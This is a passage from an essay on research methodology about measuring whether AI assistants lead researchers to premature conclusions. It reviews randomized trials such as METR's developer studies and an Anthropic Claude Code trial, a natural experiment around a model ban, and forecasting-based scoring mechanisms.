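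Free access clearly raised the number of projects started, but the small differences in papers and in an automated grader's quality scores could be due to chance. None of these outcomes shows whether anyone settled on an answer too early. A project count, for example, doesn't record what a researcher believed or how much work went into testing it.

The figures on robustness checks come closest to measuring whether researchers reach conclusions too early. In a robustness check, a researcher reruns an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the finding still holds. In the recent papers that participants shared, 39% of the people given Claude Code had used AI for such checks, compared with 28% of the controls. That might mean the Claude Code group tested their conclusions more thoroughly. But someone who used to run five checks by hand and now has an agent run the same five would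 raise the percentage without testing anything more. To distinguish these cases, the surveys would have needed to count all checks, with or without AI, and ask what the researcher did when one failed.

The surveys could also have followed one named project for each person. At three and six months, researchers would have stated their current answer, the probability that it would hold up in new data, and whether they still considered the question open. The organisers could then have tested a sample of these answers on new data.

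The results also show the effect of offering an agent, which is smaller than the effect of using one. At six months, 46% of the people given Claude Code regularly used a coding agent, compared with 27% of the control group. Suppose the offer had raised the share of early conclusions by 4 percentage points. If the offer mattered only because it got people to use an agent, the whole effect came from the 19% (46 − 27) whose behaviour it changed. Using an agent would then have raised their share of early conclusions by about 21 points (4 ÷ 0.19). The gap in use was probably wider during the two free months, so the figure would be somewhat lower.

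### More projects and no more papers

Slow publication could explain the main result just as well as haste could, with researchers starting one project after another and finishing none of them properly. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, notes that a project begun in March may not be ready to submit by September. Most of the papers submitted during the trial presumably came from projects begun before it, so the extra projects had little chance to affect the count.

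The agents may also have sped up work that wasn't holding most researchers back. Among researchers who didn't use coding agents, 56% named getting data as a moderate or large constraint and 49% named writing, but only 34% named cleaning data and coding. Among people given Claude Code, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, while 6% said they had more time to think or write. In an analysis that wasn't planned in advance, those who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial produced 23.6% more papers, which fits the idea that agents help people whose bottleneck is code.

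Premature conclusions and more careful work could both produce the same pattern. A researcher who gets a quick result, considers the question answered and moves on to another dataset will start more projects, but each paper will still take months to write. A more careful researcher may hold a paper back to run extra checks, or may test a weak idea in an afternoon, rightly drop it and start another.

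Paper output may in fact have risen. The estimated increase was 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4% to 14.5%, so papers may have increased as much as projects did. The project count is also uncertain, because participants reported it themselves. A researcher with an agent might report an afternoon's exploration as a new project, when without the agent they would only have written the idea in a notebook.

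A further survey a year later could help distinguish these explanations if it recorded what had happened to each project:

| Explanation | What the later survey would find |
|---|---|
| Publication is slow | The extra projects have become extra papers |
| Data and writing hold researchers up | The extra projects are waiting for data or a first draft |
| Researchers try more weak ideas and drop them | Many projects ended after a test that counted against the idea |
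| Researchers settle too early | Answers rest on few checks and fail in new data more often than their authors expected |
| Researchers check more thoroughly | Papers took longer, and their findings hold up more often |
| Researchers count projects differently | The extra projects are smaller, with little work in them |

Several of these could be true at once. People who settle too early on one project might also drop weak ideas quickly on another, so the survey would have to track individual projects rather than totals for each person.

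### Trials that lasted a day or less

The shorter trials can't show whether teams reopen their conclusions, but one came close to measuring how thoroughly teams search before they stop. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Abel Brodeur and others at the Institute for Replication randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, then randomly assigned each team a way of working. Some teams had no AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the article or looking at the code and data themselves. The trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it provides little evidence about what current models can do.

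Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article, look for errors in its code and propose two robustness checks. The table gives the main results.

| Outcome | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

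The search for errors bears on premature conclusions because nobody told the teams how many errors there were. Each team had to decide when it had looked hard enough, and it could leave early if it believed it had finished. Reproducing a result is less relevant because it mostly meant getting the original authors' code to run. The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. They may have stopped looking too soon, or they may have searched just as long in the wrong places.

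The organisers could have distinguished between these explanations by asking teams at the end, "What is the probability that this code contains a major error you haven't found?" They already knew of errors in some of the articles, so they could have checked the answers. If the AI-assisted teams had missed more errors and also thought it less likely that any remained, they would have been overconfident. Their leaving times would have shown whether they also stopped searching early.

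The trial also shows that comparisons within a group and participants' impressions can mislead. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts found more errors, though the difference could be due to chance. An organiser who looked only at those teams might have concluded that using AI more helps people find errors, but random assignment showed that access to AI reduced the number of major errors teams found. The teams that used AI heavily may have been more diligent. In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said that AI had sped up their work, but the trial had found no significant difference in speed between teams with and without AI.

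*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Procter & Gamble that randomly assigned 776 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, for a day of developing product ideas. Expert judges rated the ideas. Compared with people working alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, pairs without AI 0.24 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. AI therefore added 0.37 to the score of a person working alone but only 0.15 to that of a pair.

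On that day's work, a person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. But a colleague contributes objections as well as ideas, which can help prevent premature conclusions, and you can't tell from a product idea's score whether anyone raised objections. Individuals with AI also finished about 16% sooner. The organisers could have checked whether they had considered fewer alternatives by recording which ideas each person or pair rejected, asking for the probability that the chosen product would succeed in a consumer test, and then running the test.

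In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 people to work with either a human or an AI agent. Each pair produced advertisements for a think tank on a platform the researchers had built. People with an AI partner produced about 60% more per worker, with better text but poorer images. To collect evidence from outside the experiment, the researchers then published the advertisements online, where those from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well.

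Producing more advertisements per worker doesn't show that people reached conclusions too early. The online results are more useful, because each pair could have predicted before publication which of its advertisements would get the most clicks and stated how confident it was. If people with AI partners had been more confident in their choices but no more often right, the experiment would have shown overconfidence with very little extra work. However, an advertisement's results arrive within days, and its makers have no reason to keep investigating once it is online.

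### Randomising what the assistant recommends

Organisers can also give every participant an assistant and randomise what it recommends. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with 50 professional data analysts, who used an AI coding agent to analyse data and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Each of four analytical decisions, and the final recommendation, had two defensible options. A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

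On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. When asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A belief diary that asks people why they changed their minds might therefore miss the assistant's influence.

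Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. It would be one if the analysts were then confident that the other option was wrong. The study could have tested this by asking analysts for a probability for each decision and recording whether they tried the other option before rejecting it.

With enough teams, randomising the assistant's recommendations could reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. Suppose 40 teams investigate the same yes-or-no question with the same data. The assistant recommends "yes" to 20 teams, chosen at random, and "no" to the other 20. If 16 teams in each group follow their assistant and the rest conclude the opposite, 20 teams will conclude "yes" and 20 will conclude "no". Half the teams must be wrong, whichever answer is correct. If the teams' average confidence is 85%, it is 35 percentage points too high.

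The experiment works only on questions where an assistant can honestly argue either side, and a team might reasonably refuse to let a coin toss influence its research. An ordinary assistant would probably favour the same answer for all 40 teams, so the teams might all agree and all be wrong. The experiment also couldn't show whether people would be less confident on their own, unless organisers added another 20 teams with the same question and data but no assistant.

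## The case against long controlled comparisons

Most of these trials compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. Sceptics argue that this comparison is becoming unreliable, especially in trials that last weeks, because fewer researchers are willing to work without an assistant and those who are willing are becoming less typical. Their main evidence comes from METR, which ran two trials with software developers and judged the results of the second unreliable.

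### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed.

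Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

This shows how little people may learn about an assistant's effects just from using it. It doesn't show that anyone reached a conclusion too early. The tasks took about two hours each, and another developer typically reviewed the finished code.

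METR began its second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, and more of them refused to do half their work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives these refusals as the main reason METR no longer trusted its estimate.

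Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR (2026) that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 68. If the developer holds those four back from the trial, the results will show that AI saves no time.

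Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. It also had trouble with the tasks people did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

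### How the same problems affect a study of early conclusions

METR could say which way its estimate was wrong because the missing people and tasks were probably the ones that AI would have sped up most. In a study of premature conclusions, the direction of the error is less obvious. Suppose 20% of research teams conclude too early without an assistant and 40% do so with one, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. The table lists the main confounds (influences that can distort the comparison) and how each would change the organisers' estimate of that effect.

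| Confound | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Heavy users refuse to take part | Too low if assistants affect them most |
| Impatient control teams drop out | Too high |
| Teams hold back some questions | Too low if the assistant's answers to those questions are hard to check, too high if they are unusually reliable |
| Control teams use AI anyway | Too low |
| Control teams miss the AI they are used to | Too low if they settle for weak answers |
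| The assistant changes during the study | Either way, depending on the new version |
| Users become more skilled | Too high for experienced users if practice improves checking, too low if it mainly builds trust |
| People expect the assistant to be fast | Too high, unless they are on their guard |
| Teams use the assistant more when stuck | Too high in comparisons of heavy and light use |
| Organisers score only finished projects | Too high if control teams abandon hard questions, too low if failed quick answers disappear |

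*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these problems from interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running one in the summer of 2025. The 16 studies they discussed covered fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and medicine, and had a median of 110 participants.

If teams refuse to take part before random assignment, the two groups remain comparable, but the result describes a narrower population. Suppose assistants raise the share of early conclusions by 35 percentage points in the half of teams that rely on them heavily and by 5 points in the other half. The average effect is 20 points. If 60% of the heavy users and 10% of the light users refuse, the measured average will be about 14 points. Teams that drop out after assignment can distort the result more, because they make the two groups differ.

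Teams that choose their own questions will probably leave out the ones that are most tedious to answer by hand, such as finding a pattern in two years of maintenance logs. An assistant's answers to these questions may also be tedious to check, so leaving them out would hide some premature conclusions. But the assistant may be especially reliable at this kind of work, in which case leaving it out would make the assistant look worse than it is. If teams include only easy questions, few of them will reach wrong conclusions with or without an assistant, and the measured effect will shrink. Organisers can avoid these problems by choosing the questions themselves, though teams may care less about questions that aren't their own.

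If a quarter of the control teams use AI anyway and become as hasty as the assisted teams, the control group's rate of premature conclusions rises from 20% to 25%, and the estimated effect falls from 20 points to 15. The risk grows with the length of the study. If 3% of the control teams still following the rules start using AI each week, more than a fifth will have used it after eight weeks. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that cheating was a bigger worry than in a drug trial, where control patients probably couldn't get the drug.

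The researchers suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to using AI and the organisers can exclude their data. Excluding those data could introduce bias, though, because the control teams that used AI were probably the ones that were stuck. It is safer to keep them in the control group and adjust for how many teams used AI.

A control group can give misleading results even when its members follow the rules. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost an assistant after about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had one. Scientists who have used an assistant every day for a year might also settle for a weak answer if they suddenly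 had to work without it. A study would then underestimate how much assistants have changed the way people work.

Another problem is that assistants are upgraded during a long study. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) lists eight upgrades to two families of Claude models between February and September 2026, about one a month, so an eight-week study would typically include two. If every assisted team switches on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result is an average over several assistants. And if early conclusions become rarer after an upgrade in week four, the organisers can't tell whether the cause is the new model or the teams' experience. A model can also change without getting a new name. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests than when the team designed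 its experiment. Developers could give organisers access to a fixed version, but by the end the study would be testing an assistant that most people had stopped using.

Users also change with practice. Another researcher expected a complete novice to gain little from AI but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. An average over the whole study will overstate how hasty experienced users are if practice teaches teams which answers to check, and understate their haste if practice mainly makes them more trusting. Organisers can reduce the problem by training participants before randomly assigning them to groups, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial, and by balancing the groups for earlier experience with AI.

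Organisers can't hide from participants whether they have an assistant. A team that expects quick answers may stop looking sooner, whatever the assistant tells it, while a team that suspects a test of its carelessness may check more than usual. Paskov and colleagues note that organisers must decide whether expectations are a distortion or a normal part of using AI. A laboratory deciding whether to buy an assistant should probably include the effects of expectations, because its own staff will have them too, but anyone who wants to measure the effect of the assistant's answers alone should exclude them.

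Comparing heavy users with light users is especially risky, because teams ask for more help when they are stuck. Suppose half of all questions are hard. With or without an assistant, teams get 40% of the hard questions wrong and take an average of six weeks on each, while they get 10% of the easy ones wrong and take two weeks. If teams use the assistant heavily on 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones, heavy use will go with a 34% error rate and an average of 5.2 weeks per question, compared with 16% and 2.8 weeks for light use. The assistant will appear to cause both errors and delay, although it has caused neither. Organisers can avoid this mistake by comparing teams according to the group they were randomly assigned to, regardless of how much they used the assistant.

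If organisers score only finished projects, the result depends on which projects each team finishes. Suppose the assisted teams and the control teams are each given 50 easy projects and 50 hard ones, and that, with or without the assistant, teams conclude too early on 10% of the easy projects and 40% of the hard ones. The assisted teams finish everything, so they conclude too early on 25% of their projects. The control teams finish all the easy projects but only ten of the hard ones, so they conclude too early on nine of 60, or 15%. The assistant therefore appears to raise the rate of early conclusions by ten percentage points.

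A study of published papers could err in the other direction by undercounting hasty conclusions. If an assistant suggests an answer that later proves wrong, the team may drop the project without publishing its conclusion. Organisers should therefore list every question on the first day and require an answer or "unresolved" for each one on the last day.

### Comparing two assistants on one task

Sceptics would rather give everyone an assistant and vary which one they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked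 1.8 times as fast.

In this design, participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back tasks. Organisers could also hide the names of the models so that participants wouldn't expect more from the newer one.

But organisers who compare two assistants can't detect an effect common to both unless they also include a group without AI. If each assistant raises the share of early conclusions from 20% to 40%, a comparison between them will show no difference.

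Participants could also check their ideas quickly by running the script and timing it, whereas someone who believes a wrong explanation for a faulty robot arm may not find out for weeks. Participants could still have stopped looking for improvements too soon. METR could have measured this by asking them every two hours for the probability that the script could run another 20% faster, then comparing their answers with the best result anyone achieved. Even so, eight hours leave little time for contrary evidence to arrive or for anyone to reopen a question.

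A longer comparison could test ways to prevent premature conclusions. Organisers might give every team the same model for eight weeks, but instruct half of the assistants to present two rival explanations before favouring either. Teams would have less reason to refuse or cheat, because they would all have a capable assistant. A research group could use the result to decide how to set up its assistant, but not to determine whether assistants in general have made early conclusions more common.

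### What happened when Fable 5 disappeared

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes who has access to something, and researchers study the consequences. A US export control directive banned access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, and access returned on 1 July. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Using data from GitHub, a site where developers publish code and propose changes to it, Hua measured how often someone merged a proposed change into the project within seven days.

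Hua used difference-in-differences. If the merge rate of Fable 5 users fell by three points during the ban, and that of other developers fell by two, Hua would attribute only the extra point to the loss of Fable 5. From the actual data, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hua also found no clear gain from five ordinary model upgrades.

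A merge in these data is close to a declared conclusion. In a sample of 2,019 proposed changes, the developer who proposed the change also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% of the changes had no approval from any other account. Hua therefore takes a merge to mean only that the developer considered the work done. Undoing a merged change is a little like reopening a question. The share of merged changes that developers undid within 30 days was the same with and without access to Fable 5, to within 0.4 percentage points either way.

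That is weak evidence that Fable 5 didn't make developers hastier than the assistants they used in its place did. Before the release, the Fable 5 users' projects already merged about 93% of their changes within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. Hua also couldn't see repairs that developers made without formally undoing the original change, and developers who never look at the code again won't undo anything.

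The ban has further drawbacks for studying weeks of open-ended research. It lasted only 19 days, and nobody asked the developers how sure they were of their work. Most of them switched to Opus 4.8, so Hua's study, like METR's pilot, compares one assistant with another. An earlier study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, which Hua cites, comes closer to a comparison with no AI. It found no change in the overall output of experienced developers. Organisers also can't schedule a ban, so to learn how one affected people's confidence, they would need teams that were already keeping belief diaries when it began.

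One researcher in the interviews suggested a version that organisers can plan. Companies often introduce a product in stages, and they could let academics help decide who gets it first. A university that buys assistants for 40 laboratories, for instance, could draw lots to choose the 20 that receive them in the autumn and give them to the others in the spring. Nobody would have to give up a tool they already had. But the waiting laboratories might still use other assistants, and the comparison would end once every laboratory had the new one.

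METR also hopes to learn from records that people produce in their ordinary work. Kwa (2026), a researcher there, uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A study of premature conclusions can't make that assumption, because hasty work might also produce more code. Outsiders also may not be able to see the best records. When METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

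### The trialists' reply

Defenders of long trials can answer that METR's second trial went wrong partly for reasons organisers control. METR cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks contributed to the refusals, and let developers choose which tasks to submit. It now suggests higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. Higher pay would also help a long trial, but shorter experiments would leave out the weeks in which teams might reopen their conclusions.

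Some people will give up AI for more than a day if they are paid. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Of the 7,900 people screened, 2,895 met the study's conditions, which included accepting $40 a week to abstain. A scientist with a deadline would presumably want more money, and the study was about well-being and social life, not research.

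The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues kept its control group largely away from AI, but its participants were novices who did not already rely on an assistant for laboratory work. Anthropic's trial likewise avoided people who already relied on coding agents. Such people are becoming harder to avoid. Among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

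A trial can also give a useful result when some teams drop out. Suppose organisers assign 20 teams to each group, and ten of the assisted teams conclude too early. Four control teams drop out, and four of the remaining 16 conclude too early. The control group's rate is 20% if none of the missing teams would have done so, and 40% if all of them would have. The assisted teams' rate is therefore between 10 and 30 percentage points higher.

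If eight of the 20 control teams dropped out and three of the other 12 reached conclusions too early, the control group's rate could be anywhere from 15% to 55%. The organisers then couldn't tell whether the assisted teams had done better or worse. This calculation leaves out teams that refuse to join, and with 20 teams in each group, the rates would also vary a good deal by chance.

The best argument for a control group comes from METR's first trial. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and the experts had predicted the same. METR discovered that both were wrong only because it had timed similar tasks without AI. Teams that reach conclusions too early may be just as mistaken about how their assistant affects them, so asking them is no substitute for a control group.

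Whether it is worth running a long comparison of teams with and without AI assistants depends on what people want to know. A laboratory that will use AI in any case mainly needs to know which assistant and which habits lead to fewer premature conclusions, and it can learn that by giving everyone an assistant. Finding out whether assistants have made premature conclusions more common requires people who work without one. The sceptics are probably right that experienced users who pick their own tasks can no longer provide a fair comparison. Organisers would have a better chance if they chose the questions, paid well, supplied the computers and recruited teams that don't yet depend on AI, though such teams are getting harder to find.

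## How to judge a conclusion when the answer is unknown or arrives late

A study with a good control group can show that assistants change when teams stop, but researchers still have to decide which teams stopped too early. Forecasters would mostly wait for the truth and count the wrong conclusions. Researchers who study the process of inquiry would judge the work a team had done before it stopped. The two groups can disagree about a conclusion even after everyone knows the answer.

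### When the answer arrives

Suppose four robot teams explain why their arms stray, and an outside engineer then takes each arm apart.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound inquiry | The team tests the controller, sensors and gearbox and blames the gearbox, which has a worn gear | The team runs the same tests in winter and blames the gearbox, but the fault is a cable that fails only in hot weather |
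| Hasty inquiry | The team accepts the assistant's first suggestion, the gearbox, and happens to be right | The team accepts the same suggestion, but a sensor is at fault |

The hard cases are a team that is right by luck and a team that is wrong through bad luck. If a conclusion is premature when it claims more than the evidence supports or when the team stops before doing worthwhile work, only the lucky team concluded too early.

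A single right answer is weak evidence of good work. If careful teams are right 90% of the time and hasty teams 70%, and the two are equally common, a right answer raises the chance that a team was careful from 50% to only 56%. A wrong answer lowers it to 25%.

People who prefer to count outcomes reply that luck averages out. With 62 independent conclusions in each group, a study would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 70% accuracy. They also point out that speed is valuable. Suppose a careful team takes four weeks per question and a fast team takes one. In 40 weeks, the careful team gets nine answers right and one wrong, while the fast team gets 28 right and 12 wrong. The fast team does more good overall if a wrong answer does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, the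 careful team still has a net benefit equal to the value of four right answers, while the fast team has a net loss equal to the value of 32.

When errors do little harm, the fast team may be right to stop under the stopping rule, and an observer who called its conclusions premature because it ran few tests would be mistaken. Observers can also misjudge expertise. An engineer who recognises a worn gear by its sound may need only ten minutes and be right 95% of the time, but an observer needs a record of her past answers to know that she wasn't guessing.

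The other side answers that such records accumulate slowly, since a team gets only one conclusion from an eight-week project. A good record can also mislead when the questions change. For example, an assistant's first suggestion might be right 70% of the time for common faults but 20% of the time for a new kind of arm. A team that never checks will discover the difference only after several expensive mistakes.

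Judging teams by their average results also gives them a reason to avoid difficult questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves this for forecasters judged by their average Brier score. A forecaster who has an average of 0.16 and wants to keep it low should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Research teams judged by how often they are right could also skip difficult questions, so organisers should assign the questions.

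### When a good answer ends the work

Both sides look for a fault in the answer or in the work behind it. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (Wang, 2026) describes a loss that can occur without any such fault.

In Wang's example, a researcher has written that a proposed mechanism explains why an outcome recurs, but her evidence shows only that it recurs. She tries to correct the sentence and goes back to her notes, where she has grouped several reports under the heading "persistence through change". In some, the outcome recurs after a change in procedure, while in another the process continues but the outcome changes. She can't yet say what the reports have in common. She then asks a language model to revise the sentence, and it produces an accurate version that keeps the observation and makes clear that the evidence doesn't establish the mechanism. She understands the revision,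 accepts it and moves on.

Wang argues that if the researcher had kept working, she might have formed the idea that the process adjusts itself to keep the outcome stable, and that the odd report shows where the adjustment fails. That would have given her a new question to investigate. Instead, she asks the model for more cases of recurrence, and it correctly leaves out the odd report. Wang calls this early epistemic settlement. The researcher is right, suitably confident and able to explain why the answer works, so measures of accuracy, calibration and checking would not reveal a problem. She also can't apply the stopping rule, because she can't estimate the value of an idea she hasn't had.

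Wang offers only this one constructed case and no data. The argument is also hard to refute as it stands, because nobody can observe the question a researcher would have formed if she had continued. Wang would count even the discovery that the reports didn't belong together as an achievement.

Wang suggests following one difficulty through a writer's successive drafts, exchanges with the model and records of the sources she used. Researchers could see whether she returned to the difficulty, but not what she would have done without the model's answer. They could find out by randomly delaying some answers. Whenever a participant asked for help, she would first write down what she was stuck on. Software would release the assistant's answer either immediately or after two hours of her own work. Everyone would have the same total time. Experts who didn't know about the delays would later judge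 whether she had changed her question or found a use for evidence she had set aside.

If Wang is right, people who waited should form new questions more often, perhaps 30% of the time compared with 15%. A study would need about 120 independent difficulties in each group to have a good chance of detecting that gap. Similar rates in both groups would count against Wang's argument, at least as a claim that the problem is common. If the people who waited formed more new questions, but experts found them no more useful than the old ones, Wang would be right that the interruption happens but wrong about how much it matters.

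Wang cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers' ideas resembled a model's suggestions more closely when they used it from the start than when they first worked alone. This suggests that timing matters, though the experiment didn't show that anyone lost a better question. In another study that Wang cites, an assistant's help with formulating a problem increased the number of alternatives but reduced strategic focus.

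### Scoring people against each other

Some questions stay open long after a study ends, and others can never be settled, such as how many people would have died in an epidemic under a different policy. Economists have devised ways to reward forecasts on such questions by comparing them with other people's forecasts.

One method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two independent groups, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. Suppose nobody will ever open the robot arm's sealed gearbox. Three engineers in one group put the chance that it is worn at 60%, 70% and 80%, so their median is 70%. An engineer in the other group who says 65% has a squared error of 0.0025 and earns more than a colleague who says 50%, whose squared error is 0.04.

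The engineers have a reason to be honest if they expect the other group to study the evidence carefully, because their own careful estimate is then the best guide to that group's median. But everyone can also do well by giving the same lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a prize if their answers match. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

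Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in an online experiment on ten questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to reciprocal scoring, scoring against the real outcomes, or no reward for accuracy (Lehmann 2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*). Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as scoring against the outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reward for accuracy. But participants in the reciprocal scoring group were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whom they may have treated as a stand-in for the truth. Lehmann points out that two ordinary groups predicting each other might behave differently.

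A person who knows something the others don't may score better by leaving it out. In Lehmann's example, from a simpler game that rewards matching answers, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't recognise the species. An engineer who alone heard the gearbox grinding would face a similar choice. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if all 50 rely on the same AI assistant and it overlooks the fact, that chance could be close to 100%.

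*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people forecast one at a time. Each forecaster sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and states a new probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending, say 10%, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecaster has seen the most information, so her forecast serves as the answer when the true one is unknown. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on how far they moved the forecast toward the final one.

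If the previous forecast was p, a forecaster changes it to q and the market ends at r, her score is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

An engineer who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% scores about 0.17 if the market ends at 80%, and loses about the same amount if it ends at 40%. A forecaster who leaves the number unchanged scores zero, even if everyone else does the same.

The proof that forecasters do best by reporting honestly assumes that they start from the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. A shared assistant can break the second assumption. Suppose each engineer runs a separate test that identifies the true cause 70% of the time. If the first three tests all point to the gearbox, the forecast should rise from 50% to 70%, then 84%, then 93%. If the three engineers all ask the same assistant, which is right 70% of the time, they have only one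 piece of evidence, and the forecast should rise only to 70%. If they mistake its answer for three separate findings, they will push the forecast to 93%. Later forecasters who consult the assistant will push it higher, and the early ones will be paid for agreeing with them, even when the assistant is wrong.

Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, because two groups that rely on one assistant can both give the wrong cause a median probability of 90% and score almost perfectly. Organisers could recruit a comparison group that uses other sources and no shared assistant. They could also include some questions with embargoed answers, to check whether groups that agree are also accurate. Neither precaution helps if everyone has learned the same mistake from the published literature.

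People may also learn to exploit payments for agreement. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, participants in a simple game based on a related method soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than true ones. Participants paid a flat fee were more truthful. The comparison favoured the flat fee because the game made coordination unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort. Still, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend these mechanisms for science, policy or business yet.

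### Expert panels and repeat experiments

A panel of outside experts can judge a conclusion using the same blinding as for departures from a registered plan, seeing only the tests, results and costs as they stood on the day the team concluded. Each expert would estimate how likely the conclusion was to be correct given that evidence, and name any further test worth running. Traces of an assistant in a team's writing may reveal its use to the panel, so someone should first put every team's evidence into the same plain format.

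Experts who judge independently often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees. About half the variation in review scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers. If half the variation in one expert's ratings is subjective, averaging the ratings of four independent experts reduces that share to a fifth, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the experts share.

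Careful judging also takes a lot of expert time. The researchers who graded the AI agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues needed days for the reviews, which is one reason the study covered only two questions. A panel judging 40 teams would have to review less material per team, or the organisers would have to pay for months of expert time.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) suggests using reciprocal scoring to judge how useful a question is or how much insight an explanation offers. In the test of Wang's argument, each expert could be scored on how accurately she predicts another panel's ratings of the researchers' new questions. This would encourage careful ratings, but it could discourage an expert from supporting an unusual question that she alone thought important.

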